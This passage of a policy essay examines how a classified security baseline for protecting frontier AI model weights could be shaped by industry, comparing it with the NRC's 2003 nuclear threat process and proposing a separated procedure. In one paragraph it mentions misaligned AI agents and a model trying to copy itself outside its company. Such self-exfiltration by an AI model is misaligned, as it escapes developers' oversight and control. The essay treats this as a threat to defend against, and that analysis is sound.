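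*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have agencies publish hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Like the June order, it starts with how dangerous a model is, but it also ties each level to required safeguards. To become a security baseline, it would still need to describe the attacker, because nobody can tell whether a safeguard is strong enough without knowing whom it should stop.

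Nevo's proposal emphasizes realistic tests most. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and passwords supplied as if by rogue employees. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These tests would be far more frequent than the NRC's mock attacks, and the attackers would not work for the industry. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies test a company's infrastructure while private firms try to poison its models.

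Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026) that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. On that view, the government rather than the developer should decide how much protection is enough. That does not mean the government should pay for all of it, or can set a sensible standard without asking the companies how their systems work.

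The leading developers disagree about what they want from government, at least on the safety of their models. According to 高, OpenAI favours a national standard set by Congress that would override state laws. Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. These differences could make it harder for AI developers to take a common position than it was for nuclear licensees, whom NEI represented. But the three companies still sent the White House joint edits on the framework, and they might find it easier to agree on the cost of guarding their weights than on who should test their models.

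## What carries over to a classified baseline for AI developers

If the U.S. government set a classified security baseline for AI developers, officials would have to decide, as the NRC did in 2003, which attackers are realistic, what protection would cost, which threats to leave to someone else, and how to check the result. Developers would probably have more influence over most of these decisions than nuclear licensees had, although they could have less over testing. Some developers might also gain from a baseline that is too strict, which nuclear companies had little reason to want.

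### Analysing the threat

Analysts studying threats to AI developers would need more help from industry than the NRC's threat assessment staff, who did not need nuclear companies to tell them which weapons terrorists used. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about foreign hackers, but the developers know where they keep copies of the weights, who can access them, and what intruders have already tried. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would exchange such information. This exchange would probably improve the analysis, but it would also prevent the analysts from being entirely separate from the industry.

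Some possible attackers are new. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an online essay on developers' security, warns that a model used inside a company could try to copy itself outside the company. Analysts have decades of records on truck bombs but almost none on misaligned agents, and much of the evidence would come from the developers' own experiments.

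The best-known research on capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), suggests how companies could use this advantage. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In nine of the interviews, experts named information management, such as withholding facts about a model or publicising only favourable examples, as an important source of industry influence. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more about its own statistics and can always produce more of them.

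The analysts may also have ties to the industry. One interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s because there are so few credible experts who work outside the industry and would not want a job in it after leaving government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives more general reasons to expect capture in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources.

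However, foreign states attack computer networks constantly, whereas hardly anyone has attacked a nuclear plant. Analysts would therefore have more relevant cases and less room to choose a convenient interpretation. The NSA also employs people who break into networks, and they could check some of what developers say. Industry influence on the threat analysis still seems more likely than in 2003, but mainly on how an attack would work inside a company, since developers have much less to teach the NSA about what foreign intelligence services can do.

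### Collecting comments

In both industries, the companies hold the cost data. An outsider could have checked some of NEI's estimates against the price of steel or the wages of guards. But much of the cost of protecting model weights would be lost research time, because engineers would have to wait for permission or work on isolated machines. Only the developers can measure that lost time, and even they may find it hard, so officials would have more trouble spotting an exaggerated estimate than with nuclear plants.

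Secrecy would also exclude people who might supply other evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted citations from 2,664 public comments to federal agencies on AI policy. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can overwhelm officials with technical information through public comments alone.

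This is reassuring about open consultations. In a closed one like the NRC's in 2003, however, officials would hear from the companies but not from most of the people who cited the most evidence. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Academics without security clearances could not cite intelligence reports, but they could still cite research on how well a control works or how much it slows people down.

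Closed comments would also let a company secretly contradict its public position. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. A developer could call for strong security in a speech and object to most of it in a classified letter, and nobody outside the government could compare the two.

Competition between developers could help the government. A company that has already installed a control has a good reason to tell officials that it is affordable, especially if its rivals have not installed it. The NRC was less likely to hear about such disagreements between companies from NEI. Officials could bring them out by asking each developer for separate cost estimates, instead of accepting joint comments like those that three developers submitted on the June 2026 framework.

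### Deciding what to require

The private-force standard would exclude more of the threat in AI than it did at nuclear plants. The NRC was mainly concerned with terrorist groups, whereas in AI, officials worry most about attackers who work for foreign governments. A rule like the NRC's 1967 regulation on enemies of the United States could exempt developers from defending against the most serious threat they face. A milder test, based on what a private company can reasonably resist, might have much the same effect, since no company can yet buy protection against a determined operation by the most capable states.

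Leaving those attackers to the government makes sense only if some agency has agreed to stop them. The FBI can investigate a suspected spy and the NSA can warn of an intrusion, but neither guards a developer's computers. At a nuclear plant, the police can come to help while the guards hold out. But a thief might copy model weights unnoticed, and by the time help came, the developer could not get them back.

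On the other hand, the standard would be harder to justify, because companies face fewer legal limits on defending computers than on arming guards. A developer can legally encrypt its weights, limit how fast data leaves a building, and require two people to approve every copy. The law mainly restricts how it screens employees and whether it can strike back at an attacker. Most decisions to leave a threat out of the baseline would therefore depend on cost.

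Officials setting a baseline for AI developers could at least be open about considering cost, since they would face no ban like the NRC's unless Congress enacted one. Openness would make it easier to see when cost had decided the matter. It would also give developers more reason to argue about cost, because officials could lawfully act on those arguments.

Developers could also argue that regulation could make the United States lose an AI race with China, and nuclear companies could not use a similar argument as easily. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. They classified news coverage and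 say they did not measure how much capture occurs. But their results agree with the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which experts said that companies regularly make the argument about China to policymakers.

Strict security could help China catch up by slowing American research, but the theft of an American model could also help China catch up. A developer that objects to a security baseline because of the first risk should also have to estimate the second.

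The government is also a customer. A developer that supplies the military or the intelligence agencies can make its case to officials who want its next model soon and may not welcome a delay. The same officials could refuse to buy from a developer with poor security, which would give them more leverage as customers than the NRC's commissioners had. But that threat is credible only if they have another supplier. With so few companies at the frontier, industry influence on the final decision seems more likely than it was in 2003.

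### Writing the guidance and running the tests

Developers would probably have the most influence over compliance guidance. Attack methods and computer systems change quickly, so officials would have to revise the guidance often, and each revision would give developers another chance to shape it. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into regulation, because they would avoid new spending and force their competitors to match them.

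In other industries, both companies and governments have written poor guidance. Mitch and colleagues report that the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the best practices of a leading standards organisation. They also report that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. An agency that wants to write the guidance itself therefore needs enough technical staff to keep it current.

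According to Birhane and colleagues, the European Union's recent code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. Those protections are not security requirements, and, as at the NRC, successively weaker drafts do not by themselves prove that the companies caused the changes.

Testing is the one stage where industry influence could be less likely for AI than for nuclear power. Government hackers can attack a developer's network repeatedly and with little warning, and the developer does not need a second guard force during a test, as a nuclear plant does. The hackers would still need the developer to give them a real employee's access to imitate an insider, and the developer might object that a test could interrupt an expensive training run.

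Developers should not be allowed to vouch for themselves instead. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, Mitch and colleagues report, and in 2019 auditors who checked a sample found some without multifactor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords. Automated checks can fail too. Researchers found that some scanning tools used to certify payment card companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

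### Pressure for a weaker baseline or a stricter one

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture covers both rules that are too weak and rules that protect large companies from competition. Most of their interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The cost of training already keeps most companies out. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured U.S. AI policy, although many were concerned about its influence.

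The interviews took place in early 2024, when there was little American AI regulation to capture, and the sample was small and not random. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the same view. It argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, although large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

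A security baseline could favour large developers even if they never asked for that. Suppose compliance cost every developer $350 million a year, an invented figure. That would be 1.75 percent of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion a year, but 35 percent for one that spends $1 billion. The larger company might object but pay, while the smaller one might have to stop training frontier models. This would not be capture if the smaller company's models were just as dangerous to lose, because thieves would have as much reason to target them. It would be closer to capture if the larger company had pressed for costly controls that did little to stop any realistic attacker.

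Large developers could also press for a baseline that is too weak but still burdens their rivals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. If officials adopted those developers' current practices as the baseline, the leading companies would have to spend little and newcomers would face an expensive effort to catch up, but foreign intelligence services could still get in.

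There is little public evidence of how developers lobby on rules for their own security, but the evidence on AI rules in general is better. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to narrow the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. A developer could use the same tactics on a security baseline, since a company just below the threshold would not have to comply. The industry can afford to try. TechCentral.ie cites a study by two campaign groups that put its yearly lobbying spending in the European Union at €151 million, up 55 percent since 2021.

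A thief could become a competitor, which gives AI developers a reason to want good security that nuclear companies did not share to the same degree. But this has not prevented basic lapses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company began its limited release. They are not reported to have taken the weights, but a foreign intelligence service would presumably have tried to do more than use the model.

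### A recruited insider under two procedures

The following example, which uses invented figures, shows how much the procedure could matter. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit engineers who have legitimate access to a developer's model weights. The developer could isolate the machines that hold the weights, screen its staff more thoroughly, and require two people to approve every copy.

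| Yearly cost per developer | Developers' estimate | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over five years | $80 million | $50 million |
| Staff and screening | $150 million | $100 million |
| Slower research | $500 million | $200 million |
| Total | $730 million | $350 million |

Suppose also that a theft would do $20 billion of harm, that the chance of one is 5 percent a year at each developer, and that the controls would halve it. They would then prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year:

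$20 billion × 0.025 = $500 million

The controls are worth buying at the independent office's estimate of $350 million a year, but not at the developers' estimate of $730 million. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of the cost of slower research. If the office accepted the developers' figure for that item alone, its total would rise to $650 million and the controls would not be worth buying.

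If only $4 billion of the harm fell on the company itself, the controls would save it an average of $100 million a year. It would have a sound commercial reason to oppose them even at the lower price, although society would gain $150 million a year.

In a merged procedure, like the NRC's in 2003, the analysts send developers a draft that includes the recruited insider. The developers reply that they already screen their staff, that the controls would cost each of them $730 million a year, and that catching spies is the FBI's job. The analysts then recheck their files, which contain several cases from other industries but none in which an engineer copied a frontier model for a foreign state. They conclude that the threat is not well enough established and remove it from the draft.

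An honest analyst could defend each of these steps. But the officials who approve the baseline receive a list without the insider and may not know that the insider was once on it. Nobody checks the $730 million figure. The FBI does not learn that the developers are relying on it. Because the baseline does not include an insider, government hackers later test the developers without inside help, and the developers pass.

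In a separated procedure, the analysts finish their assessment before the developers comment. They record the 5 percent estimate, their reasons and their doubts, and give a dated copy to the agency's inspector general. After that, they can correct the assessment only by adding a signed note that explains what new evidence changed their minds. Another office with its own engineers collects the developers' cost estimates and arrives at $350 million. The officials who make the decision receive both the assessment and the cost estimate.

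The officials might still leave insider threats out of the baseline because companies cannot lawfully check their employees against intelligence files. Suppose their decision states that reason, makes the FBI responsible for detecting the recruitment of employees, and attaches the FBI's written agreement and the number of agents it will assign. A reviewer with a security clearance could then see that the legal limit explains the lack of stricter employee screening, but not the lack of a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. The officials would have to add that rule or give a better reason for omitting it.

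The separated procedure would not always lead to a stricter baseline. If the cost office had confirmed the developers' estimate, the officials would have been justified in leaving the controls out and would have had a good answer to anyone who accused them of capture. The procedure could also expose a baseline that was too strict. If a large developer proposed an expensive control, the officials could check whether the frozen assessment included the attacker that the control was meant to stop.

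### Objections to the separated procedure

Analysts who never speak to developers may write an unworkable baseline. They might assume, for example, that a company keeps its weights in one vault, when it needs copies in many data centres to serve its customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that security proposals that ignore implementation costs will "lead to further inertia", and that companies must design controls with the people who will work under them in mind.

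Much of this objection no longer applies if the analysts describe only the attacker and other officials work out the defences with the developers. Some of it still applies, because the chance that an attack will succeed depends on how a company stores its weights. The analysts could send developers written technical questions before finishing their assessment, leave cost out of the exchange, and keep the answers on file. A developer might slant its answers, so government hackers should check some of them. These steps make separation more expensive and less complete for AI than it would have been for the NRC, whose analysts could study truck bombs without asking a power company.

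Another objection follows from Mitch and colleagues' view that consultation is a source of legitimacy. Companies may not accept rules they had too little part in making. Under the separated procedure, developers could still comment on cost, feasibility and deadlines, and could send the deciding officials a written rebuttal of the threat assessment. They would lose only the chance to persuade the analysts in private.

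Companies' willingness to comply is also an incomplete test of a baseline, because they may comply most readily with one that requires little. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of the seven systems they studied produced the best security, because too little performance data was public. A baseline also needs legitimacy with people outside the companies it covers. Wei and colleagues mention public advocates and independent reviews of rules as possible safeguards. An advocate with a security clearance could argue for stronger protection in a closed consultation, but the public would have to trust someone who could not report on it.

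Delay is a more serious concern for AI than it was for nuclear plants. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the UK government has assessed that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate they would almost triple in the six months between two of the NRC's regular threat reviews, and a slow procedure could produce a baseline that is already out of date. But freezing an assessment need not take long. The NRC could have treated its staff's two reports from autumn 2002 as fixed, at least for the threats they covered, and lost almost no time.

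The hardest objection to answer is that officials can record an empty reason, writing that a threat is "not reasonable for a private company to resist" every time they want to leave one out. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Officials setting a classified baseline might not expect a court challenge, so they could take even less care.

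A recorded reason is useful only if someone can check whether it is true. A reviewer can check a claim that the controls would cost more than $500 million a year, but can do very little with the word "unreasonable". Likewise, naming the FBI as the agency responsible for a beyond-baseline threat achieves nothing if the FBI has not agreed to take it on, or has agreed without assigning anyone to the work.

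### Evidence for each safeguard

The nuclear case supports some of these safeguards much better than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence from the nuclear case | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mock attacks | Strong. They exposed failures at 27 of 57 plants before 2001 and later found weaknesses that documents did not reveal | Whether testers can safely imitate a foreign state inside an AI developer |
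| Written reasons from each official | Moderate. The commissioners' written votes let auditors reconstruct why they disagreed | Whether having to give checkable reasons changes decisions |
| Separate office for industry comments | Weak. The NRC adopted this in 2006, but there is no public sign that it changed a later DBT | Whether it works when analysts need the industry's technical knowledge |
| Frozen threat assessment | Indirect. The January 2003 draft let auditors see what the staff later changed | Whether analysts would soften the assessment in advance |
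| Early review by cleared outsiders | Indirect. The auditors' review led the NRC to change its procedure, but came three years after the vote | Whether an earlier review would change the baseline itself |
| Named agency for each beyond-baseline threat | Slight. The NRC could name agencies for air attack, but none is publicly known for the two weapons | Whether any agency would accept responsibility for stopping state spies |
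| Independent cost estimates | None. No one is known to have checked NEI's figures | Whether an outside office can measure slower research |
| Explicit criteria for excluding a threat | None. The NRC refused to adopt them | Whether officials would follow them when the cost is high |

Most of this evidence shows that the lack of a safeguard caused trouble, which is weaker than evidence that the safeguard would have prevented it. An agency can also adopt a safeguard only on paper. The Government Accountability Office recorded its recommendation on criteria as implemented even though the NRC had rejected it. A similar record for an AI baseline would prove little unless someone checked how officials made their next decision.

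An agency could test the frozen assessment fairly cheaply before officials relied on it. It could give several pairs of analyst teams the same intelligence about threats to AI developers and let only one team in each pair meet the companies. A single pair would not be enough, because some differences between the teams' threat lists would be ordinary disagreement. But if the teams that met the companies kept leaving out the same threats that are expensive to defend against, and could not point to a technical fact the other teams had missed, the agency would have good evidence that the meetings were affecting the analysis.
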